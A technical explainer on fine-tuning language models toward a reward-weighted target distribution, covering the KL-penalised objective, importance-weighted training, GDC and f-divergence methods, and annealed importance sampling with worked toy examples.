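# Training language models toward reward-weighted distributions without preference data

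## The reward-weighted target and what is needed to train toward it

Reward-weighted training fine-tunes a language model, adjusting one that already writes fluent text so that it writes more of what its developers want. It starts from the existing model and a function that scores any response the model might give. Together these define a target distribution, in which each response's probability is proportional to its original probability times a factor that grows exponentially with its score. Training moves the model toward this target, which is also the optimum of the objective behind reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual procedure for turning a raw text predictor into an assistant.

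### Responses, scores and the target

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities assigned to its tokens. For a given prompt x, the model therefore defines a distribution over complete responses y, written π(y|x). It takes little compute to sample a response from this distribution or to calculate the probability of a particular response.

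The model before this training is the reference model, π_ref. The reward r(x, y) is a number that scores response y to prompt x. The reward-weighted target is then

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where the temperature β is a positive number that sets how strongly the reward counts, and Z(x), the normalising constant, is the average of exp(r/β) over responses drawn from the reference model. Dividing by Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Many papers call Z the partition function and π* the tilted distribution. Some also multiply the reward by a constant where this formula divides by β: in *Discrete Tilt Matching* (2026), a method for text models that fill in masked tokens, the factor is exp(A·r), so A is 1/β and a larger A means stronger optimisation.

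For example, suppose a prompt has only four possible responses, A to D, with the reference probabilities and rewards below. At β = 1, the products in the fourth column sum to Z = 3.565, and dividing each product by Z gives the target distribution.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Probability × exp(r), β = 1 | Target, β = 1 | Target, β = 5 | Target, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
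| A | 0.60 | 0 | 0.600 | 0.168 | 0.532 | 0.003 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 0.815 | 0.229 | 0.325 | 0.010 |
| C | 0.09 | 2 | 0.665 | 0.187 | 0.119 | 0.022 |
| D | 0.01 | 5 | 1.484 | 0.416 | 0.024 | 0.966 |

D's probability rises from 0.01 to more than 0.4. B's reward of 1 is above the reference model's average of 0.53, but B loses probability at β = 1 because a response gains only if exp(r/β) exceeds Z, and B's factor of 2.72 does not. A few responses with very high rewards can therefore lower the probability of others with above-average rewards. A response with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero whatever its reward, so the target can only redistribute probability among responses the reference model already produces.

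### The target as the optimum of a penalised reward

The exponential form looks arbitrary until one asks which distribution collects the most reward while paying a price for leaving the reference model. The price is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution p lies from another, q:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) · log( p(y)/q(y) )

It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, and its value generally changes when p and q trade places. For one prompt, the quantity to maximise is

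J(π) = E_π[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where E_π means the average over responses from π. Both terms are averages over the same responses, so they combine into one:

J(π) = −β · E_π[ log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) − r(x, y)/β ]

By the definition of the target, log π_ref + r/β equals log π* + log Z. Substituting gives

J(π) = β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive and is zero only at π = π*, so the target is the unique maximiser of J, and the maximum value is β log Z. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022), in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, prove the identity and conclude from it that if a network cannot represent π* exactly, maximising J still selects the available network with the smallest KL(π ‖ π*).

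In the toy case with β = 1, the target has an average reward of 2.68 and a KL divergence of 1.41 from the reference model. Subtracting the KL from the reward gives 1.27, which matches log 3.565. The reference model has an average reward of 0.53 and no KL penalty, so it scores 0.53. A model that always answers D gets the full reward of 5, but its KL penalty is log 100, or 4.61, so it scores only 0.39, less than the reference model.

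The derivation does not assume a particular training algorithm. Tan and Hong (2025) stress in *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* that the target's form follows from the objective, whether the optimiser is PPO or GRPO (two common reinforcement learning algorithms) or something else. An algorithm can still stop well short of the target or approach it from a different direction.

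The side matters because KL is not symmetric. Reverse KL, KL(π ‖ π*), is the one in the identity. It averages over the trained model's own responses and penalises the model for producing what the target makes unlikely. Forward KL, KL(π* ‖ π), averages over the target's responses and penalises the model for missing some of them. Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *PosteriorBench*, a benchmark of methods for sampling rare model behaviours, use the two as measures of realism and coverage. The always-D model shows how far apart they can be. Its reverse KL to the target at β = 1 is 0.88, a moderate number, since D is the target's most likely response. Its forward KL is infinite, because the target also produces A, B and C and the model never does. (The penalty in J is a third divergence, between the trained model and the reference model, and should not be confused with either.)

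### What β does

When β is very large, every factor exp(r/β) is close to 1, so the target is close to the reference model. As β shrinks toward zero, the probability concentrates on the response with the highest reward. If several responses tie, they share the probability in their reference proportions. The table shows the target at β = 5, 1 and 0.5. The best attainable objective, β log Z, is a softened maximum of the reward. It rises as β falls, from near the reference model's average reward of 0.53 when β is very large, to 1.27 at β = 1, and toward the maximum reward of 5 as β approaches zero.

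The ratio of two responses' target probabilities is their reference ratio times exp(Δr/β), where Δr is the difference in their rewards. Z cancels, so the rewards affect the ratio only through their difference. Adding the same constant to every reward for a prompt therefore leaves the target distribution unchanged, as Z and every response's unnormalized probability grow by the same factor. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) prove this in *Direct Preference Optimization* for any shift that depends only on the prompt. For example, a grader who marks every answer to a hard question ten points too low doesn't change the target.

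Multiplying all rewards by a constant does change the target. Doubling them has the same effect as halving β, so β can be interpreted only if the scale of the reward is known. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, rescaled their learned reward to mean 0 and variance 1 over the reference model's outputs and used β = 0.1 for summaries of news articles. On that scale, if one summary's reward is one standard deviation higher than another's, the target multiplies its probability relative to the other by e^10, about 22,000. For summaries of Reddit posts they used β = 0.03, which makes the factor around 3 × 10^14. A β that looks mild can therefore define an extreme target, and any error in the reward is exponentiated too. In other experiments they adjusted β during training to hold the KL from the reference model at a chosen value, partly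 because runs with the same β ended with quite different KLs.

Conditioning on a yes/no property is a limiting case. If every response with the property gets a reward of 0 and every other response gets minus infinity, the factors become 1 and 0, Z becomes the probability that the reference model shows the property, and the target is the reference model restricted to responses that have it. A reward of 1 for yes and 0 for no gives the same target in the limit as β goes to zero. If C and D are the acceptable responses in the toy case, Z is 0.10 and the target gives C 0.9 and D 0.1. They keep their old proportions because a yes/no reward does not distinguish between them. With the 1-and-0 reward at β = 1, acceptable responses rise only from 10% to 23% of the total; at β = 0.1 they make up 99.96%. Xun and colleagues study the exact conditional target, with properties such as containing a profanity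 or a Chinese character.

### Where the objective came from, and the Bayesian reading

Ziegler and colleagues took the KL penalty from earlier work on dialogue and music generation and applied it to OpenAI's GPT-2. They gave three reasons for the penalty. It keeps outputs varied, and it stops the model from drifting to text on which the reward is no longer valid. In their style tasks, it was also part of the task itself, because human raters judged only the style and the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic. They also stated the optimal policy, in the form above, without deriving it.

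Three years later Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, argued that the penalty needs a better justification than its useful side effects. Bayesian inference updates a prior belief in the light of evidence to give a posterior. They treat π_ref as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence and π* as the posterior. Maximising J is then variational inference, a standard technique for fitting a manageable distribution to a posterior that is too hard to handle directly. If the reward is the log-probability that a response has some property, and β = 1, then π* is exactly the posterior given by Bayes' rule. For most rewards the Bayesian view is closer to an analogy, because a score such as 7 out of 10 is not a log-probability.

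They begin their argument against the plain reinforcement learning view with what happens without the penalty. The optimum is then a model that gives only its top-scoring response, and they cite losses of fluency and diversity of this kind in translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation. They add that methods which minimise a divergence to a target without using reinforcement learning work about as well, and conclude that matching the target accounts for the success. The paper's most useful point seems to be that choosing the target and approximating it are separate problems, so a model can match a badly chosen target perfectly or fail to match a good one. Hwang, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Monte Carlo*, apply this separation to agents built on commercial models whose weights they cannot change. They keep the same target, now over whole sequences of actions, and approximate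 it by sampling at run time without training the underlying model.

Alignment researchers have disagreed about whether keeping a model near its original distribution is principled or a workaround. Some argue that a model should give the single best response if there is one, and that if users want ten different drafts, the reward should account for variety. They consider closeness to a distribution of web text a poor substitute for either, and think the penalty for moving away from it mainly keeps the model exploring and slows its changes enough for the reward model to keep up. Others doubt that the reward will ever be good enough to optimise outright. They value the reward-weighted target because it is a conditioned version of the original model, which suits a system meant to represent text or the world accurately. Korbak and colleagues also make the practical point that a model that keeps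 a full distribution can express its uncertainty, and that the single most likely output is often poor.

The practical evidence gives the patch view some support. Although it otherwise favours the Bayesian reading, *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) acknowledges that explicit penalties often change little compared with stopping training at a chosen KL. Korbak and colleagues also admit that their account offers little guidance on settings such as β. The mathematics of the target is the same on either view. The disagreement is about how good a prior the reference model is, and that will differ between a model of web text and one already tuned on good answers.

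### Scores without preference pairs

The best-known route to this target uses a different kind of data. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, learns from pairs: two responses to one prompt, and a record of which one a person preferred. Its derivation turns the target formula around to express the reward,

r(x, y) = β · log( π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) + β · log Z(x)

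and puts this into the Bradley–Terry model, which makes the probability that y₁ beats y₂ a logistic function of r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂). Both rewards contain the same β log Z(x), so the subtraction removes it. What remains is a classification loss that raises the log-ratio log(π/π_ref) of preferred responses relative to that of rejected ones, with no separate reward model and no Z to estimate.

"Without preference data" means that the trainer has a scoring function instead of preference pairs. It can get a numerical score for any response, including one the current model just produced. This makes training more general than with preference pairs. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, describes the restriction to preference data as DPO's main downside, since policy-gradient methods accept any reward, including one that a program verifies. The drawback of using a scoring function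 is that a single scored response leaves nothing to subtract, so Z(x) stays in the equation.

"Without preference data" describes the trainer's input, but the score may still have been learned from preferences. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) explains that in standard RLHF the reward model is a network first fitted to human comparisons and then used as a scoring function. Ziegler and colleagues asked people to pick the best of four texts and fitted reward models to some 5,000 such choices for style and 60,000 for summaries. Other scores need no comparisons. A classifier can learn from labelled examples, a language model can grade text against written criteria, and a checker can compare a final answer with the known one or run a program's tests.

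Ziegler and colleagues also tried one of these, training a classifier to tell positive from negative Amazon reviews and using its log-odds as the reward for cheerful story continuations. Human labellers preferred the model trained on human comparisons in 77% of cases. This result comes from one task and an old model, but the classifier has a clear weakness as a reward, because a detector of favourable product reviews is an imperfect measure of what people find positive and happy in fiction. Training without preference data avoids the cost of collecting it, but the score may not measure the right thing.

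### Why training needs sampling

In the toy case, computing Z took four multiplications and a sum. The story continuations in the 2019 experiments were 24 tokens long, with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so each prompt had about 7 × 10^112 possible continuations, too many to score. Present-day responses run to thousands of tokens. The target's numerator is easy to compute for any particular response, but Z also depends on all the other responses. There is also no direct way to sample from π*, because its next-token probabilities are not readily available.

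Rejection sampling avoids both in principle. It draws responses from the reference model and keeps each with probability exp((r − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest possible reward. The kept responses are exact samples from the target. In the toy case at β = 1, this takes about 42 draws for each response kept. For a yes/no property, the average number of draws per kept response is one over the property's probability, or 100,000 for a behaviour that appears once in 100,000 responses. To obtain exact samples for their benchmark, Xun and colleagues drew a billion responses of at most 50 tokens each, from a model with only 0.8 billion parameters, to cover 20 prompts.

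Keeping every draw and weighting it takes less computation. Ziegler and colleagues did this to find out how close their trained models came to the optimum for the review classifier. They drew many continuations from the reference model and weighted each by exp(r/β). A significant gap remained after the two million training continuations of their main experiments, and longer training largely closed it. The check worked only near the reference model, because at larger KL divergences, where their trained models kept earning higher rewards, they could not practically draw enough samples to estimate the optimum.

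## Training on importance-weighted samples

Ziegler and colleagues used weighted samples to check a finished model, and the same samples can be used to train one. This is ordinary fine-tuning with each response's loss multiplied by its weight, and it minimises forward KL.

### Forward KL as maximum likelihood

Write π_θ for the model in training, where θ stands for its adjustable parameters. For one prompt, forward KL splits into two averages over the target:

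KL(π* ‖ π_θ) = E_π*[log π*(y|x)] − E_π*[log π_θ(y|x)]

Training cannot change the first average. Minimising forward KL therefore means maximising the second, the average log-probability that the model gives to the target's responses. This is maximum likelihood, the objective of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to reproduce example responses. A developer with a large set of responses drawn from π* could simply fine-tune on them, using the gradient

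∇KL(π* ‖ π_θ) = −E_π*[∇ log π_θ(y|x)]

Importance sampling supplies a substitute for that set. Let q be any distribution that can produce every response the target can. An average over the target then equals a weighted average over q:

E_π*[f(y)] = E_q[ (π*(y|x)/q(y|x)) · f(y) ]

The ratio π*/q is the importance weight. Computing it exactly requires Z, so implementations use the unnormalised weight w(y) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / q(y|x), which is Z times the importance weight. If q is the reference model, π_ref and q cancel, and w(y) is exp(r(x, y)/β).

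In the toy case at β = 1, the normalised weights of A, B, C and D are 0.28, 0.76, 2.07 and 41.6. All four are positive, so a training step on any of them raises its probability, even A's. A's probability still falls overall because D, when sampled, has 148 times A's weight, and the probabilities must sum to one.

### Normalising the weights and the bias this causes

Leaving out Z(x) only changes the size of the training step when there is a single prompt, but with several prompts it changes what the model learns. In the earlier example, a grader marks every answer to one hard question ten points too low. This doesn't change the target for that question, but at β = 1 it shrinks the raw weights by a factor of e^10, so the question has almost no effect on training unless the trainer divides by Z(x).

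The usual remedy is to draw n responses to each prompt and divide each weight by their sum:

E_π*[f(y)] ≈ Σ w_i f(y_i) / Σ w_i

This self-normalised estimator doesn't need a separate value of Z, but it is biased because the same draws determine the numerator and the denominator. A single draw always gets a weight of 1, whatever its reward, so with n = 1 the estimator reproduces q. The bias shrinks roughly as 1/n. In the toy case, D's true share is 0.416, but its average estimated share is 0.01 with one draw, about 0.28 with 64 draws and 0.407 with 1,000. Most of the shortfall at 64 draws comes from sets that contain no D, which occur with probability 0.53.

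Adding prompts does not remove this bias. Random noise in the weights averages out over a large training set, but the bias has the same direction on every prompt, giving too little weight to rare responses with high rewards.

### Sampling once from the reference model

The simplest algorithm descends from reward-weighted regression, which Peters and Schaal introduced in 2007 for a control problem in robotics. For a language model it has three steps:

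1. Draw n responses to each prompt from the reference model.
2. Score them, compute exp(r/β) for each, and divide by the prompt's total.
3. Fine-tune by minimising −Σ w̄_i log π_θ(y_i|x), where w̄_i is the normalised weight.

The samples do not depend on the model being trained, so they can all be drawn and scored before training. Jiao, Chen and Li (2025) derive this objective in a theoretical note, *Connections between reinforcement learning with feedback, test-time scaling, and diffusion guidance*, and call it "RL-free alignment".

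Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF in an SFT Way*, arrive at the same loss, which they name Variational Alignment with Re-weighting (VAR), and test it. Their implementation departs from the derivation in two ways. It trains on responses from an existing dataset instead of draws from π_ref. Weighting those by exp(r/β) leads to the dataset's own distribution tilted by the reward, which is a different target unless the dataset resembles the reference model's output. It also has only one response per prompt, so it cannot normalise within a prompt. Du and colleagues instead estimate Z from the other responses in the training batch:

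Ẑ(x_i) = (1/B) Σ_j exp(r(x_i, y_j)/β) · π_ref(y_j|x_i)

where B is the batch size, 8 in their experiments. They justify this by assuming that the batch covers the space of responses uniformly. Taken literally, the formula has a problem. A response written for another prompt has a minuscule probability given x_i, so the sum consists almost entirely of y_i's own term. The factor exp(r(x_i, y_i)/β) then appears in both the weight's numerator and its denominator and cancels, leaving about B/π_ref(y_i|x_i). Unless the code rescales these probabilities, the reward has little influence on the weights.

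The reported scores are still good. Du and colleagues trained Llama and Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on 8,500 examples and tested them on 8,200 conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. The 1-billion-parameter Llama had an average reward of 25.9 before training, 45.7 after DPO and 57.4 after VAR. When both methods started from a model that had already gone through SFT, the gap narrowed, with DPO at 63.0 and VAR at 65.8, and on the 3-billion-parameter Llama DPO scored slightly higher. On a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, VAR scored 67.3 and GRPO, which generates new samples throughout training, scored 68.2. VAR took 42 minutes per pass through the data, and GRPO took 2 hours 54 minutes.

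These averages come from the same reward model that supplied the training weights, so they measure proxy reward. GPT-4's judgments provide some independent support. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama already tuned as an assistant, GPT-4 preferred VAR's answers to the dataset's preferred answers on 78% of the helpfulness prompts, compared with 52% for DPO's answers. But the reward tables do not include plain SFT on the same responses, so we cannot use them to separate the effect of the weights from the effect of fine-tuning on good text.

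In an ablation on general benchmarks, the models trained on the best-scored of four answers to each prompt. They averaged 68.3 when Z was estimated from eight samples drawn from the reference model, and 68.4 when it was estimated with the batch formula. Since the two methods gave nearly the same result, most of the gain may have come from selecting good answers.

#### Resampling and rejection

A trainer can use the weights to choose which responses to train on, rather than to weight the loss. In *ARM*, Pang, Xiong and Zhou (2024) drew 32 responses per prompt, picked one with probability proportional to exp(r/β), and fine-tuned on the picks with equal weight. They treat this as a form of expert iteration, in which a model learns from improved versions of its own output. Jiao and colleagues prove that the distribution of the picks converges to the target as the number of draws goes to infinity,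 provided the rewards are bounded.

The number of draws limits how far the procedure can move from the reference model. A response can be picked only if it is among the n draws, so its probability can rise at most n-fold, and the KL divergence of the picks from the reference model is at most log n, or about 3.5 nats for 32 draws. Lowering β further turns the procedure into best-of-N but cannot take it past this limit.

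Pang and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. GPT-4 judged the model's answers against the ones people had preferred. The figures are win rates in per cent.

| Test set | SFT only | Resampling, then maximum likelihood | PPO | DPO | Resampling, then DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm (instructions) | 36.7 | 41.9 | 46.8 | 46.8 | 50.1 |
| TL;DR (Reddit summaries) | 43.7 | 57.2 | 63.5 | 65.8 | 71.0 |
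| Anthropic-HH (dialogue) | 52.7 | 62.4 | 63.6 | 67.3 | 77.7 |

Maximum likelihood on resampled responses beat SFT but trailed PPO in every case. The last column shows the recommended method, which resamples two responses per prompt, uses the reward model to estimate the probability that each is the better one, and trains on that probability with the DPO loss. The comparison suggests that the samples were useful and that maximum likelihood used only part of the information in them, perhaps because it ignores how bad the discarded responses were. Raising the number of draws for the recommended method from 16 to 32 lifted its AlpacaFarm win rate from 47.8 to 50.1, but 128 draws reached only 50.6. Win rates don't measure distance from the target distribution, so this plateau doesn't show that 32 draws are enough to match that distribution.

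Rejection sampling followed by ordinary SFT avoids the bias because the responses it keeps are exact samples from π*. However, it requires a known maximum reward and discards information. In the toy case, it keeps about 24 of 1,000 draws, whereas the same draws, if weighted, count as about 56 samples by the measure explained below. Its advantage is that it computes gradients only on the 24 responses it keeps. When the reward is a yes/no property and the target is the conditional distribution, all weights are one or zero, and the two methods are the same.

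### How many samples a weighted set is worth

The effective sample size of a weighted set is

n_eff = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i²

The effective sample size n_eff equals n when all weights are equal and approaches 1 when a single weight dominates. As n grows, the fraction n_eff/n approaches 1/(1 + χ²), where χ² is the average squared difference between π*/q and 1 over samples from q. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) describes this relationship and shows that estimates of bounded quantities are accurate once n is well above 1 + χ². In the toy case at β = 1, the fraction is 0.056, so 1,000 samples give 56 effective samples. D alone contributes 97% of the average squared weight.

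The need for samples rises steeply as β falls:

| β | KL(π* ‖ π_ref) | exp(KL) | 1 + χ² | Effective fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.016 | 1.02 | 1.04 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 4.1 | 17.9 | 0.056 |
| 0.5 | 4.34 | 76 | 93 | 0.011 |

The exp(KL) column shows roughly how many samples accurate estimates need. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) considers the logarithm of the normalised weight, log(π*/q), whose average over responses from the target is KL(π* ‖ q). If the logarithm typically fluctuates by s around that average, about exp(KL + O(s)) samples are enough for accurate estimates, and exp(KL − O(s)) are too few. This result holds for both the plain and self-normalised estimators, and the threshold is sharp when s is small compared with the KL. For a yes/no property of probability p, s is zero and exp(KL) is exactly 1/p. In the toy case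 at β = 1, s is about 2, which is larger than the KL, so 4 samples is only a rough guide, and D takes 100 draws on average to appear once.

This threshold is hard to reach for long responses, because the KL between two language models is a sum over tokens and small differences add up. If the target's KL from the sampling distribution averages 0.05 nats per token, a 400-token response has a KL of 20 nats, and the threshold is exp(20), or about 485 million samples for one prompt.

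Sample counts based on variance, such as 1 + χ², can be much larger than necessary. Chatterjee and Diaconis give an example in which each sample is 100 tosses of a fair coin, and the samples are used to estimate results for 100 tosses of a coin that lands heads 75% of the time. Their formula gives about 480,000 samples, with an uncertainty of roughly a factor of 100 either way, while the variance gives 4.9 billion. The variance figure is larger because squaring the weights lets a few enormous, very rare ones determine the result. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026), an analysis of rare-event sampling, gives a case where the mean squared error is infinite although the KL is finite and the theorem still applies. It also derives from the theorem an error term that shrinks only as the inverse fourth root of the sample size, so halving it takes 16 times as many samples. This term comes from an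 upper bound that Chatterjee and Diaconis warn may not be tight.

Their theorem also shows that with far too few samples, a self-normalised estimate almost certainly puts all of the target's probability on low-weight responses, even if these make up little of the target. This is worrying for training because the error can't be detected from the sample. If 64 draws in the toy case contain no D, the formula for n_eff gives about 36, which looks healthy. If one D turns up, n_eff drops to about 3.5, although the sample has become more informative. Chatterjee and Diaconis therefore distrust variance computed from the sample as a test of convergence. So although a low effective sample size is a reliable warning, a high one may only mean that the important responses are missing.

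*Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) gives the two remedies as drawing more samples or reducing the divergence between q and the target, for example by using intermediate targets.

### Capping large weights

Capping the weights takes less compute. If the trainer limits exp(r/β) to 20 in the toy case, the effective fraction rises from 0.056 to 0.44, so 1,000 draws give an effective sample size of 443. But D's share of the weighted average falls from 0.416 to 0.088, and drawing more samples does not restore it. When samples come from the reference model, capping the weight at c is the same as capping the reward at β log c. Training is then accurate for a different target, in which D's reward is 3 instead of 5. All responses with rewards above the cap also get the same weight, so training no longer distinguishes between them by reward.

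Du and colleagues object to a related kind of clipping, used in PPO and in A-LoL, an offline method they compare with VAR. Both methods limit the ratio between the current model's probabilities and an earlier model's to a narrow band around 1. Du and colleagues argue that this flattens differences between responses with similar rewards. In their example, two responses with rewards of 100 and 99 end up about equally likely, whereas the target at β = 1 would multiply the odds of the first over the second by 2.7. They treat the clipped ratio as fixed during an update and ignore that PPO repeatedly refreshes its earlier model, so their argument applies more directly to A-LoL, which compares with π_ref throughout. Clipping slows the model's movement in both methods, but whether it also changes where the model ends up depends on the rest of the algorithm.

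### Sampling from the current or a recent model

Changing q is the more thorough remedy, because samples from the model in training need less correction as it gets closer to the target. Suppose that partway through training it produces A to D with probabilities 0.40, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.20. Sampling from it instead of the reference model raises the effective fraction from 0.056 to 0.73 and lowers the chance that 64 draws all miss D to less than one in a million.

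Distributional policy gradients (DPG), which Parshakova and colleagues introduced in 2019, use this idea. With q = π_θ, the forward-KL gradient becomes

∇KL(π* ‖ π_θ) = −(1/Z) · E_π_θ[ (P(y)/π_θ(y|x)) · ∇ log π_θ(y|x) ]

where P(y) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r/β) is the target before normalisation. It resembles the standard policy gradient of reinforcement learning, with P/π_θ in place of the reward. The resemblance is only partial, as Korbak and colleagues point out: this "reward" changes with the model, and the algorithm does not maximise its average. That average is always Z.

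In 2021 Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman built a version that samples from a recent snapshot of the model, as part of a framework named Generation with Distributional Control (GDC). It works as follows:

1. Set both the model π_θ and the sampler q to copies of the reference model.
2. Draw a batch from q and compute the weight P/q for each response.
3. Update the model by the average of (P/q) · ∇ log π_θ.
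4. Estimate whether the model is now closer to the target in forward KL than the sampler is. If so, copy the model into the sampler.
5. Repeat from step 2.

The fourth step keeps a bad update from spoiling the next batch of samples.

GDC was designed for a wider class of targets, including ones where a property should appear in a set share of responses. Its target is proportional to π_ref · exp(Σ λ_i φ_i), where each φ_i is a feature of the text, such as whether it mentions a woman, and the coefficients λ_i are chosen so that each feature has the required average. Once these coefficients are fixed, this is a reward-weighted target with Σ λ_i φ_i in place of r/β. For example, raising a property from 10% of responses to 50% requires a λ of log 9, or about 2.2.

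#### Baselines

Korbak and colleagues reduced noise in the gradient by subtracting a baseline from the weight P/π_θ. Subtracting a constant doesn't change the average gradient, because the model's probabilities always sum to one, which makes the average of ∇ log π_θ over its own samples zero. The natural choice of constant is the average weight, Z. The benefit is clearest at the end of training, when π_θ equals π*. P/π_θ − Z is then zero for every response, so the updates stop. Without the baseline, every sampled response would still have weight Z, and the updates would cancel only on average. Z doesn't depend on θ, so the trainer can estimate it from all batches so far. When the samples come from q, the baseline becomes Z · π_θ/q to correct for the change of sampler.

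The baseline makes some factors negative. At the start of the toy case, A's factor is 1 − 3.57 = −2.57, which lowers A's probability. Du and colleagues warn against negative weights in general, because a loss of the form −w log π_θ with negative w has no minimum, so the optimiser can keep lowering the loss by driving a response's probability toward zero. This objection mostly doesn't apply to the baseline of Korbak and colleagues, because its contribution to the gradient is proportional to π_θ · ∇ log π_θ, which shrinks as the response becomes unlikely.

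They tested the change in 2022 on ten tasks with GPT-2 small, which has 117 million parameters. Some tasks required a particular word, such as "amazing", which appeared in about one in 10,000 of the original model's samples. Others required a topic, a sentiment, or a balance, such as mentioning women in half of the texts. On the six tasks where every output had to have the property, plain policy gradients satisfied the requirement quickly but lost diversity. The KL-penalised method of Ziegler and colleagues lost less diversity, but its training was unstable. Both versions of GDC stayed closer to the original model, and the version with the baseline had lower gradient variance. In the "amazing" task with batches of 256, the baseline version reached a 50% success rate after a million samples, and the version without it never did. With batches of 2,048, even the baseline version needed four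 million samples.

#### Other divergences

The noise comes partly from forward KL itself, whose weight grows in direct proportion to π*/π_θ. Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*, extended the algorithm to the family of f-divergences, which measure the distance between two distributions through a convex function f of their ratio. Their method, f-DPG, rests on one formula:

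∇D_f(π_θ ‖ π*) = E_π_θ[ f′(π_θ/π*) · ∇ log π_θ ]

The term −f′(π_θ/π*) acts as a reward, and changing the divergence changes only this term. The table gives its value for responses A and D in the toy case at the start of training, when π_θ equals the reference model and π*/π_θ is 0.28 for A and 41.6 for D.

| Divergence | Pseudo-reward, with ρ = π*/π_θ | For A | For D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | ρ | 0.28 | 41.6 |
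| Reverse KL | log ρ − 1 | −2.27 | 2.73 |
| Jensen–Shannon | log(1 + ρ) − log 2 | −0.45 | 3.06 |
| Total variation | +0.5 if ρ > 1, −0.5 if ρ < 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure built from each distribution's KL to their average, weights samples much as forward KL does when ρ is small, but its weights grow only logarithmically when ρ is large. This reduces D's weight without capping it, so the optimum is still π* if the model can represent it. A practical drawback is that Z is now inside the logarithm, so an error in estimating it can distort the relative sizes of the updates, whereas with forward KL it only rescales them.

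Go and colleagues compared the four divergences on thirteen tasks, which included using required words, reducing gender and religious bias, writing factually consistent summaries and generating code that compiles. No divergence was best on every task. Training on Jensen–Shannon often gave better results than training on forward KL, even when measured by forward KL. A perfect optimiser training on forward KL would reach the lowest possible forward KL, so the advantage must come from the training process, most likely from a less noisy gradient. The models had 127 million to 1.5 billion parameters, which is small by present standards, but the differences persisted as size increased.

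Even when samples come from the model being trained, the first batches can miss rare responses, because the sampler is still the reference model in the first rounds. The algorithm can't learn from the responses those batches miss, whichever of these divergences it uses. In the recent benchmark by Xun and colleagues, which uses yes/no properties, neither GDC nor the f-DPG variants improved on rejection sampling followed by fine-tuning with the same amount of compute.

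## Annealed importance sampling and other gradual routes to the target

Reweighting cannot recover a good response that never appears in the samples. Gradual methods are designed to avoid this problem by moving from the reference model to the target through intermediate distributions, each close enough to the last that a modest number of samples is enough to get from one to the next. Some of these methods only produce samples, which can then be used to train the model by maximum likelihood, while others retrain the model at every stage.

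The intermediate distributions scale the reward by an annealing level s between 0 and 1:

π_s(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(s · r(x, y)/β) / Z_s(x)

The distribution at level s is the reference model when s = 0 and the target when s = 1. It is also the target at temperature β/s, so raising s lowers the temperature, which is why the method is called "annealing". In the toy case at β = 1, D's probability is 0.01 at s = 0, 0.083 at s = 0.5 and 0.416 at s = 1.

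### Neal's algorithm

Annealing was an inexact technique until Neal (2001), in *Annealed importance sampling*, showed how to give each annealed sample a correct importance weight. One run for one prompt works as follows:

1. Choose levels 0 = s₀ < s₁ < … < s_K = 1. Draw a response y₀ from the reference model and set its weight w to 1.
2. At level k, multiply w by exp((s_k − s_{k−1}) · r(x, y_{k−1})/β).
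3. Apply a random move that turns y_{k−1} into y_k and leaves the distribution π_{s_k} unchanged.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 up to level K, then output y_K with its weight w.

The factor in step 2 is the response's unnormalised probability at the new level divided by that at the old one. The reference probabilities cancel, so computing it takes only the reward. The condition in step 3 means that a large set of responses that follows π_{s_k} before the move still follows it afterwards, although individual responses may change. One way to meet this condition is detailed balance, where the flow of probability from y to y′ equals the flow back. *Annealed importance sampling for Ising models with mixed boundary conditions* (2022) uses detailed balance but notes that a weaker condition is enough. It also omits the move at the last level, since the weight is already complete.

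Averaging w over many independent runs estimates Z, and the weighted responses can go into the maximum-likelihood loss in place of simple importance samples.

#### Why the weights are correct

Write f_k(y) for π_ref(y|x) · exp(s_k · r/β), the unnormalised distribution at level k. The claim is that after level k, for any function h of the response,

E[w · h(y_k)] = Σ f_k(y) h(y)

It holds at level 0, where w = 1 and y₀ comes from the reference model. Suppose it holds at level k − 1. Multiplying the weight by f_k/f_{k−1} turns Σ f_{k−1} h into Σ f_k h. The move then replaces y by y′ with some probability T(y′|y), which gives

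Σ_y f_k(y) Σ_y′ T(y′|y) h(y′)

Because the move leaves π_{s_k} unchanged, Σ_y f_k(y) T(y′|y) equals f_k(y′), so the expression is still Σ f_k h. The claim therefore holds at every level. At the last level, setting h = 1 gives E[w] = Z, and dividing the general formula by Z gives the average of h over the target.

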